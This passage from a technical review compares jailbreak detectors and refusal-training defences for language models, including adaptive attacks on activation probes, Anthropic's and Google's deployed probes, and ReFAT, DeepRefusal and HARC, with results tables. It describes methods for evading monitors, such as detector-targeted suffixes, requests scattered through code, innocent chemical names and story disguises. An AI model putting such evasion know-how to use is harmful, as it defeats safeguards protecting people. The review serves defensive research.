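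Derya and Sunar attacked the full version of RTV, giving the attacker complete knowledge of the detector. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, compared with 47 of 100 for the attack on JBShield, and took about 13 times as much computation. With only 100 requests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Derya and Sunar designed both RTV and the attacks, and they tested only Llama-3-8B.

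They explain the low success rate by a conflict between the attacker's aims, but their measurements suggest otherwise. They argue that suppressing refusal moves the scores away from the pattern of harmless prompts, which the attacker also has to imitate. Yet the attack on JBShield suppressed refusal and also moved the scores of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. Across both attacks on RTV, only 11 of 200 prompts evaded detection, but all 11 also overcame the model's refusal. If the aims conflicted, some prompts should have evaded RTV and still been refused.

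A simpler explanation is that matching 15 related scores at once is difficult. The attacker can change them only by choosing tokens, and each token affects several scores. This difficulty would still make RTV harder to evade than JBShield, but a better search might overcome it, whereas a better search could not remove a true conflict.

Attackers can also use methods other than optimized suffixes. RTV detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, the iterative rewriting attack, and 72% from AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. The 7% figure therefore measures RTV's resistance to one form of adaptive attack, and a well-informed attacker might exceed it.

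### Four more detectors and MTK

Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive tests on their own detector, MTK, and on four others, HiddenDetect, GradSafe, SaP and HSF, using Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 7B. HiddenDetect compares activations with a list of refusal words, and GradSafe uses gradients. SaP uses several flat boundaries to enclose a safe region at one layer. HSF is a small neural network that takes the final layer's activations at the last few tokens as input.

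For each detector, the researchers optimized suffixes to produce an agreeable reply and lower that detector's score. They set the thresholds to flag 5% of benign prompts, and the actual false-positive rates in the tests ranged from 3% to 9%:

| Detector | Llama-2: detected | Llama-2: attack success | Vicuna: detected | Vicuna: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
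| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

HiddenDetect had caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks and SaP 73%, so the drop comes from targeting the detectors, not from using suffixes alone. SaP's failure also shows that adding more flat boundaries may not help much, because each one constrains only one more direction and a few of them still leave an attacker thousands of dimensions to work with.

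Zhang and colleagues estimated the success rates by multiplying the share of prompts that jailbroke the model by the share that escaped detection, which is correct only if the two are independent. If suffixes that escape detection are less likely to jailbreak the model, the true rates are lower. This hardly matters when detection is near zero, but it matters more for MTK, where the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

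MTK held up much better than the others, but the attack on it was less direct. MTK's scores depend on the ranks of nearby reference prompts, which change in jumps and so have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. Zhang and colleagues instead tried three substitutes that pulled activations towards benign reference prompts, one of which also pushed activations away from harmful reference prompts. The estimated success rate was at most 19% across all the versions they tried on Llama-2.

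MTK might still fail against a better attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found its suffix with a search that used no gradients, so a lack of gradients is not a complete defence. A stronger reason for doubt is that, in later static tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK missed most SAA prompts in Llama-2 and nearly all of them in Vicuna, although nobody had designed those prompts to evade it.

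SAA, an existing attack, got past MTK far more often than the attacks built to evade it, so the adaptive tests probably did not find MTK's worst case. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different benign prompts to set the threshold, and Tehabsim and colleagues did not check whether every SAA prompt worked as a jailbreak.

### A monitor that reads upcoming words

In October 2026, Mosafer's *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* tested a different kind of monitor, mostly on models with 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. At each layer, the monitor takes the activation at the last prompt token and estimates which words that activation makes the model more likely to produce. It then counts how many of the top words are on a list of safety-related words, and raises an alarm if the count is higher than for 95% of benign prompts.

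Mosafer compared ordinary GCG suffixes with suffixes that also aimed to silence the monitor. In this table, an attack works if the reply begins agreeably, whether or not the monitor detects it:

| Model | Ordinary suffix: worked | Ordinary suffix: alarms | Monitor-aware suffix: worked | Monitor-aware suffix: alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 48% | 22% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 84% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
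| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Targeting the monitor reduced the success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 50 prompts per test. Targeting it was unnecessary in the two Qwen models because ordinary suffixes already set off no alarms. In a smaller test on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, neither attack set off any alarms.

The monitor was weak even without an attack, catching only 20% to 80% of plain harmful prompts in a separate test, depending on the model. An agreeable opening also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. When a language model graded a sample of 15 answers from each test on the three smaller models, it rated at most 13% of any sample as harmful. A second, stricter grader rated up to 47% as harmful.

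Mosafer also reports that harm remained detectable along difference-in-means directions when the monitor no longer detected it. The main evidence is a gap score, which is the projection onto these harm directions minus the monitor's standardized reading. The gap stayed positive in the three smaller models, but it can do so just because the monitor's reading fell. If the projection drops from 1 to 0 and the monitor's reading drops from 1 to −1, the gap rises from 0 to 1 even though the projection has lost its harm signal. The result suggests that the harm directions were harder to suppress, but the attack targeted only the monitor and was not designed to suppress them.

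A further claim is that a trained version of the monitor, which used logistic regression on word counts from all the layers, resisted an attack aimed at it. Suffixes targeting this version worked on 1 of 15 prompts in the smaller Qwen model and none in the larger one. But ordinary suffixes worked on only 2 of 15 in each model in the same comparison, so the decline could easily be due to chance. The trained monitor also raised no alarm on any attacked prompt, whether or not the suffix targeted it. It would therefore not have blocked any of the attacks, and could have made them less successful only by making the search for suffixes harder.

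## Probes trained on attacks at Anthropic and Google

Most of the detectors discussed so far were trained on plain requests and read only the prompt, often just its last token. A company that runs its own model can also collect real attempts to misuse it, train a probe on them, and score every token of a conversation while the model writes its reply. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google each published a study of probes built for their own products. Anthropic's paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presents a system that strongly resists jailbreaks. Google also deployed probes, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judged in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that detectors were still far from withstanding attacks.

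### Scoring a whole exchange

Anthropic found two ways around its previous classifiers, which checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, such as computer code, and have the model put it back together. Or they could have the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the reply looked harmless by itself. Such a reply is easier to recognize next to the prompt that set up the false names, so the newer classifiers read both together. A probe on the reply automatically takes the prompt into account, because each activation reflects every earlier token in the conversation.

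At each token, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the activations from all layers into one long list h and computes a weighted sum:

z = w · h + b

This is still a linear probe with a single direction, but the direction lies in a much larger space. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, h has 188,416 numbers.

Scoring every token creates many chances for a false alarm, so the researchers trained the probe on the average score of the latest 16 tokens. If 15 harmless tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, still below a threshold of 0. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

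The labels cause another difficulty. Each training exchange has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe must give a score before the conversation is over. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers avoided this by weighting the error at each token t according to its averaged score z̄:

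weight of t = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ), summed over all tokens s

If a harmful exchange has three averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, equal weights would make the two low scores account for about 98% of the error, and training would mostly raise them. The formula's weights are about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995, which reduces the low scores' share to about 14%. In a harmless exchange, the formula puts most of the weight on the tokens closest to causing a false alarm. This weighting suits a detector that stops the reply at the first flag.

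### Results for the probe alone

The researchers trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The threshold allowed the probe to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

The attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than for a small language model that Anthropic had fine-tuned as a classifier, and almost as low as for a classifier about three times that size, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The averaging and the weighted loss each lowered the rate on their own, but combining them worked best.

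Anthropic's probe also let more attacks through when it read only every second or every fourth layer, whereas extra layers had helped Derya and Sunar's detector little. A probe that reads more layers has more weights to fit, so the improvement in Anthropic's probe doesn't show that attacks leave some layers unaffected.

An attack can fail because the model refuses or gives a harmless answer, so a success rate of 1.4% does not mean that the probe flagged 98.6% of the attacks. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged any part of the reply, even if some harmful text came first, and they acknowledge that this may make the rate too low. They cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Although all the detectors had the same false-positive rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

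The attacks were static, so the low rate is evidence that a linear probe can generalize to new attackers, but not that it can withstand an attack aimed at its weights. The result is still far better than those for probes trained on curated prompts. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from training on attacks, because the model, the subject, the number of layers and the text the probe reads all changed too. The paper doesn't report results for the same probe trained without attacks or restricted to the prompt.

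The clearest advantage is cost. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds the results, which takes two operations per number. In the 46-layer example, this comes to:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The probe's count excludes the operations needed to compute the activations, because the chat model has to perform them anyway.

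### The probe in Anthropic's full system

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe does not decide alone. It scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on the same 7,000 exchanges, the probe and the classifier made different enough mistakes that combining them blocked more attacks than either did alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two fine-tuned classifiers. This is a little surprising, since the probe was trained to reproduce the judgements of another fine-tuned classifier.

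In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can therefore use a much lower threshold than when it was tested alone. An attack has to score below the top 5.5% of traffic to avoid the second check, instead of below the top 0.1%.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system through a bug bounty programme. It gave them eight harmful questions and counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them at least half as well as an unprotected model would. The table compares the final system with three earlier designs that had no probe:

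| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's rate comes from one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. The two-classifier design had five in about 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time (assuming independent attempts). The counts are therefore too small to show that the probe made the system more robust. They do suggest that it made the system about eight times cheaper without an obvious loss of robustness.

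Anthropic stresses that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on all the questions. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. So the failure to find one in a shorter campaign is weak evidence that none exists.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield is a counterexample for open models. The argument could still hold for Claude, because attackers cannot compute its activations. But the red-teaming tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

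### Combining scores over long prompts

Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the user's side of the conversation, before the model replies. Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with prompts much longer than those in the training data. Their long test prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request somewhere in the text.

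A probe needs a rule for combining its token scores into one score for the prompt. An invented example with a threshold of 0 shows why the rule matters:

| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest 16-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 16 tokens at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Same request plus 9,984 tokens at −2 | −1.99 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless: 999 tokens at −2, one at 10 | −1.99 | 10 | −1.25 |

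Surrounding text dilutes the overall average, as added suffix tokens did in an earlier example. Using the highest token score detects the request but also flags the harmless prompt because of one stray score. Using the highest 16-token average classifies all three correctly. It would still miss an attack that spread its harmful tokens out, since a window with four tokens scoring 4 and twelve scoring −2 averages −0.5.

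Kramár and colleagues compared linear probes with more complex ones. An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, which makes it nonlinear. It then learns a relevance score aⱼ and a harm score vⱼ for each token j, and computes:

prompt score = Σ exp(aⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

The probe adds up several such scores, each with its own learned weights. Relevant tokens count for more, but the other tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh them. Suppose one token's relevance score is 8 and every other token's is 0. The relevant token then has about 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of a million. Another probe, called MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with the highest harm score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest average.

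The table shows false positives on harmless prompts and the share of harmful prompts that each detector missed. The last row is a separate check in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and judges it:

| Detector | False positives, short | False positives, long | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, published jailbreaks | Missed, AI-written disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
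| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Maximum-based | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Attention in windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

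The two linear rows are the most relevant to whether a linear direction holds up. The two kinds of probe share the same training and differ only in how they combine token scores. Switching from the overall average to the highest moving average, a method that Kramár and colleagues took from earlier work at Anthropic, reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 70.5% to 3.0% and hardly changed false positives on ordinary short prompts. For most of these jailbreaks, the harm signal was apparently still present at some tokens, but the overall average had hidden it.

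However, the moving-average probe flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 0.5% and 8% for the overall average. Many of these false alarms probably come from averaging over too few tokens. The latest token had half the weight in the moving average, so in the toy example, a single token at 10 after many at −2 would raise the average to 4. Anthropic's 16-token average would rise only to −1.25. The test data also had no harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers, so the probe may have flagged some jailbreaks because of the wrapper.

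The comparison may also be unfair to linear probes. On other datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a linear probe fit with logistic regression had reached 0.944 in earlier work. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe missed 3.0% of them after training only on short prompts.

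Google's researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the uncertain ones. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combination can have a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the uncertainty ranges were wide.

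### Why the papers sound different

Kramár and colleagues write that "we are a long way from adversarial robustness in this domain". Their main reason is that published jailbreaks got past every method more than 1% of the time, although one probe in their results missed only 0.8% of these jailbreaks. That probe also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. They add that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

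The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected at Google missed 2.4% of the published jailbreaks, and Anthropic's probe had an attack success rate of 1.4%. These figures are close but measure different things. Google counted every attack prompt that escaped detection, whether or not it would have worked on the model, while Anthropic counted only those that also produced a harmful answer. The two papers differ in tone partly because they judge probes by different standards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its probe does about as well as classifiers that use more compute. Kramár and colleagues also found that their best probes matched language models, but they judged both against an attacker who needs only one jailbreak to work.

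In Google's harshest test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each harmful request inside a story, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of the disguised requests. The final test used only one rewrite per request, although the paper calls it adaptive red-teaming. In an earlier version, the attacking model was told after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and the target model, but ten rounds with this feedback worked no better than ten separate attempts without it. A newer model might make better use of the feedback, so the worst-case miss rate is probably higher than 42.5%.

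The training data could explain some of those misses. Google trained its probes on 3,175 prompts, which included plain requests for help with attacks and 41 multi-turn attacks but no jailbreaks. Anthropic excluded from its test set anyone whose exchanges it had used to train its classifiers, which implies that the training data included other people's jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's probe could also use the reply, which may contain recognizable instructions even when a story in the prompt hides its purpose.

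Results also depend on how the threshold is set. Anthropic fixed the false-positive rate on ordinary conversations. Google minimized a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. With a weight of fifty instead of ten, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts rather than 0.7%, but it missed 7.7% of published jailbreaks and 69.6% of the disguised requests.

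Finally, cyberattacks are probably harder for any detector to identify, because a programmer checking code for weaknesses may write almost the same request as someone planning to exploit them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text without using a probe, flagged 14% of harmless short questions about security and missed 9% of undisguised attacks. Many errors in Google's tests therefore come from the difficulty of telling harmless requests from attacks, or from wrong labels, which Kramár and colleagues suspect in some cases.

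### Later safeguards against cyberattacks

Anthropic has since used probes for this harder subject. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, probes monitor three categories of cyber misuse. The security company NeuralTrust describes the safeguards on the later Claude Opus 5 as a two-stage system like Sonnet 4.5's, in which a probe checks all traffic and a trained classifier checks suspicious conversations.

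Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except for a looser rule on vulnerabilities in source code. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests. This "safety margin", which lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, was larger than for earlier models. Anthropic expected to block a large fraction even of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. We can therefore infer little about how often harmless security requests get through from the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic's system achieved in its trial on Sonnet 4.5.

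Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to block a request than Opus 5's. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of its five severity levels, so high-severity jailbreaks may still exist. The finding applies to all the safeguards together.

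## Fine-tuning models to keep the directions active under attack

A developer who controls a model's weights can retrain it to keep refusing harmful requests during jailbreak attempts, rather than just trying to detect attacks from its activations. Three methods use the safety directions to do this. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) and DeepRefusal remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. HARC trains the model to keep both the harmfulness and refusal directions active on harmful prompts. Each method greatly reduced jailbreaks in its own paper, but other researchers appear to have retested only ReFAT, and it performed much worse in their tests.

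### Refusing without the refusal direction

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to behave well under them. Searching for a new jailbreak at every training step takes a lot of compute. R2D2, which does this, needs about 2,566 forward passes per step. Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. Their method, ReFAT, suppresses that direction directly instead of searching for jailbreaks, and needs only about 1.5 forward passes per step.

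Every four steps, ReFAT recomputes the difference in means at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. In a random half of the steps, it subtracts this vector from the activations of harmful requests in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. The model learns to refuse these requests with and without the subtraction, and to answer harmless requests normally. Averaged over examples, the loss is:

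loss = −½ log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log p(refusal | harmful request) − log p(answer | harmless request)

In the toy model, subtracting (4, 0) moves the average harmful prompt from (3, 1) to (−1, 1), which is the harmless average. The model then has to rely on something other than the difference between the averages to refuse such a prompt. The finished model runs without this subtraction.

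Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that the refusal direction is close to the worst possible disturbance. Their evidence is that directions from the last few layers damaged refusal about as much as the worst of 99 random vectors. But 99 random vectors cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, and a deliberate search might have found a far more damaging one.

They tested three models on 400 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates before and after training, and the share of harmless but alarming XSTest prompts that the models answered:

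| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Refusal direction removed | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 2.1% → 0.9% | 7.1% → 5.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 13.0% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% | 92.8% → 18.8% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

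Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.7 points. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left GCG's success rate on Llama-3 at 28.3%, so removing the direction during training helped. Two methods that need more compute, because they search for harmful changes to the model's internal values, did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama-3, with attack success rates of 11.8% and 9.1%. ReFAT's advantage over them was clearer against PAIR and against attacks that remove the refusal direction.

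### Two retests of ReFAT

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested a publicly released ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B. They used the same three judge models for attack success as the original paper, but got quite different results:

| Test on Llama-3 8B | Yu: original model | Yu: ReFAT | Muhamed: original model | Muhamed: ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG succeeded | 27.1% | 13.3% | 27.7% | 30.6% |
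| PAIR succeeded | 29.9% | 11.5% | 55.1% | 30.0% |
| Attack succeeded with direction removed | 53.3% | 10.4% | 85.1% | 4.4% |
| XSTest answered | 97.2% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 60.4% |

ReFAT still protected against removal of the direction, the attack used in its training, but not against GCG. It also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts, so some of the protection against other attacks may just reflect a greater tendency to refuse. The released model may differ from the one in the original paper. For XSTest, Muhamed and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, while Yu and colleagues used models trained to judge whether answers are safe, which may be worse at noticing refusals.

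Muhamed and colleagues then made the attack adaptive. After removing the refusal direction, they computed a new one from the remaining activations, removed that too, and repeated this for up to eight rounds. The attack success rate against ReFAT peaked at 60%. The attack also badly damaged the model's writing. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, was 7.37 without an attack, 2.46 after one round and 4.01 after eight.

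Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT with its default settings on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested four attacks that edit a model's weights to remove refusal, and a prefill attack. Their overall score combines resistance to attack, answer quality, willingness to answer harmless questions and general knowledge. ReFAT scored below the undefended model in five of the eight cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score (from 0 to 1) under the prefill attack rose from 0.10 without ReFAT to 0.53 with it.

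Both teams were comparing ReFAT with a defence of their own, and default settings tuned for three older models may work poorly on others. Muhamed and colleagues did try several settings on five more models. ReFAT cut the success rate of direction removal to between 0% and 8.4% in three of them, but only to 57.6% in Mistral and 52.9% in GLM-4. ReFAT can therefore work well against direction removal in some models, but the evidence that it also works against jailbreak prompts is weak.

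### Removing one direction at random places

DeepRefusal comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. (This is not the Xie team behind GradSafe.) It finds one refusal direction before training, using the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues, and never updates it. During training, it picks each layer with a probability of one half and, within each chosen layer, each token with a probability of one half. At those places it removes the direction:

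x′ = x − q · m · (r̂ · x) r̂

Here q is 1 if the method picked the layer and 0 otherwise, and m is defined the same way for the token. On average, the method removes the direction from a quarter of all layer-token pairs. The model can still compute the direction at the other pairs, so it has a chance to rebuild a refusal signal that an attack has suppressed.

DeepRefusal also trains against prefill attacks. Some training examples begin with the opening of a harmful answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. Xie and colleagues tested the method on four models, with the following attack success rates before and after training. The last column gives the share of 200 harmless but alarming prompts that the trained models refused:

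| Model | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefill | Refusal direction removed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.0% → 2.0% | 87.1% → 0.2% | 86.8% → 0.4% | 92.5% → 0.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 34.0% → 6.0% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 30.1% → 0.0% | 90.4% → 36.9% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.0% → 8.0% | 86.5% → 73.5% | 95.8% → 0.2% | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 46.0% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 0.0% | 17.5% → 0.0% | 78.9% → 0.0% | 30.5% |

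DeepRefusal failed against CodeAttack in Mistral, whereas Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own activations on harmful content, cut the attack's success rate to 15.4%. Xie and colleagues say that DeepRefusal doesn't significantly increase refusals of harmless prompts, but they give no refusal rates for the models before fine-tuning. Llama-3 refused 29.0% of harmless prompts with DeepRefusal, 39.5% with ordinary refusal training, and 16.5% with Circuit Breakers. DeepRefusal hardly changed MMLU scores, but it lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94.

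A further experiment on Llama-3 separated the two parts of the training:

| Training | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefill | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Direction removal only | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Direction recomputed during training | 14.0% | 7.5% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

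Either part alone left the model more vulnerable to GCG than it had been before training, at 24.0%. Resistance to suffixes therefore needed both parts, not just the removal of the direction.

The last row seems to be evidence against ReFAT, which also recomputes its direction. Xie and colleagues found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. But the prefill result in that row is suspicious, because training on harmful openings alone had reduced the prefill figure to 3.0%. Something other than recomputing the direction may have gone wrong in that version.

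Yu and colleagues found that ReFAT's remaining failures often involved answers in other languages. DeepRefusal did well on this weakness, cutting attack success rates in Llama-3 from 20–29% to below 1% on harmful prompts translated into five languages, including Tamil and Malayalam. No independent team appears to have retested DeepRefusal. Brugere and colleagues describe the method but leave it out of their comparison.

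### HARC's coupling loss

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both concentrate on refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to train harmfulness as well, because they had found that some jailbreaks suppress one direction and leave the other active. For each prompt, HARC measures two cosine similarities at selected layers:

- a = the similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction
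- b = the similarity between the activation at a template token after the instruction and the refusal direction

The coupling loss depends on whether the prompt is harmful:

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, 0.5 − b)

harmless prompt: max(0, a) + max(0, b)

The loss is positive when a harmful prompt has either similarity below 0.5, or when a harmless prompt has either similarity above zero. For a harmful prompt with harmfulness similarity a = 0.6 and refusal similarity b = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training pushes only the refusal similarity up. For a harmless prompt with a = 0.2 and b = −0.1, the loss is 0.2, and training pushes the harmfulness similarity down.

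HARC applies the same formulas to the reply, using the average activation over its first 32 tokens and separate directions computed from replies. The full loss is:

total = prompt coupling + reply coupling + 10 × drift + refusal loss

The drift term measures how far the model's word predictions on harmless conversations have moved from the original model's. Its large weight helps protect the model's general ability. The refusal loss trains the model in the ordinary way to refuse harmful requests.

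The coupling loss adds a separate penalty for each direction, and neither penalty depends on the similarity to the other direction, so the loss doesn't directly tie the two together. But it trains the model to make both similarities high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, and the model may therefore learn to raise them together. Chua and colleagues also describe the coupling as indirect.

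HARC chooses layers where harmfulness and refusal have different directions, but where each concept's direction is similar in the prompt and the reply. It starts with two layers and increases to four (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B). Every 200 steps, it recomputes the directions and blends them with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of 30%.

### What HARC's scores measure

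Chua and colleagues report that HARC cut average attack success 4.67-fold on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75-fold on Qwen-2.5-7B. Their "attack success rate" is not the share of attacks that worked. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and they rescaled the average:

harm score = (average grade − 1) / 4

Three refusals and one fully harmful answer give a score of 0.25. So do four answers graded 2, the grade for a warning or general information. The 4.67-fold figure is therefore a reduction in average harm, and the share of successful attacks could have fallen by more or less. The table shows harm scores before and after training, with 100 prompts per attack, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused:

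| Model | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception (nested stories) | CodeAttack | Average | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% |
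| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.605 → 0.047 | 0.647 → 0.095 | 0.208 → 0.013 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% |

The averages combine attacks with very different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, CodeAttack's score fell only 1.2-fold, while the mean score for the other three attacks fell about 17-fold, so an attacker who could choose among the four would choose CodeAttack.

HARC barely changed general ability in either of the smaller models, and they refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than before. RepBend, which also reshapes activations, had lower average harm scores than HARC, 0.078 in Llama and 0.019 in Qwen, but the models trained with it refused 88% and 100% of XSTest prompts. Circuit Breakers scored 0.120 in Llama and 0.509 in Qwen, with few refusals. HARC thus had the best balance of the methods tested, although the larger models refused more harmless prompts after training. On a second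 set of harmless requests, refusals in Qwen-2.5-72B rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

The coupling terms do seem to help. With only the refusal and drift terms, Llama's average harm score over three of the attacks was 0.233, compared with 0.120 for the full method. But coupling only the prompt also gave 0.120, and coupling only the reply gave 0.113. Chua and colleagues argue for using both because the full method refused the fewest harmless prompts. In Llama, it refused 3.5% of them, compared with 3.9% for prompt-only coupling, a difference of about one prompt in 250.

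### Changes in geometry and changes in behaviour

HARC is the only one of the three methods whose paper measures the directions on jailbreaks after training. Training made the harmfulness and refusal directions much more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. DAN persona prompts and PAIR prompts moved into the region of ordinary harmful prompts, as intended. But CodeAttack stayed among the harmless examples, whether measured on the prompt or the reply.

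Chua and colleagues explain the failure on CodeAttack by saying that the loss gives almost no training signal to activations nearly perpendicular to both directions. The mathematics points the other way. For an activation x at an angle θ to a direction, the gradient of the cosine similarity has length:

sin θ / ‖x‖

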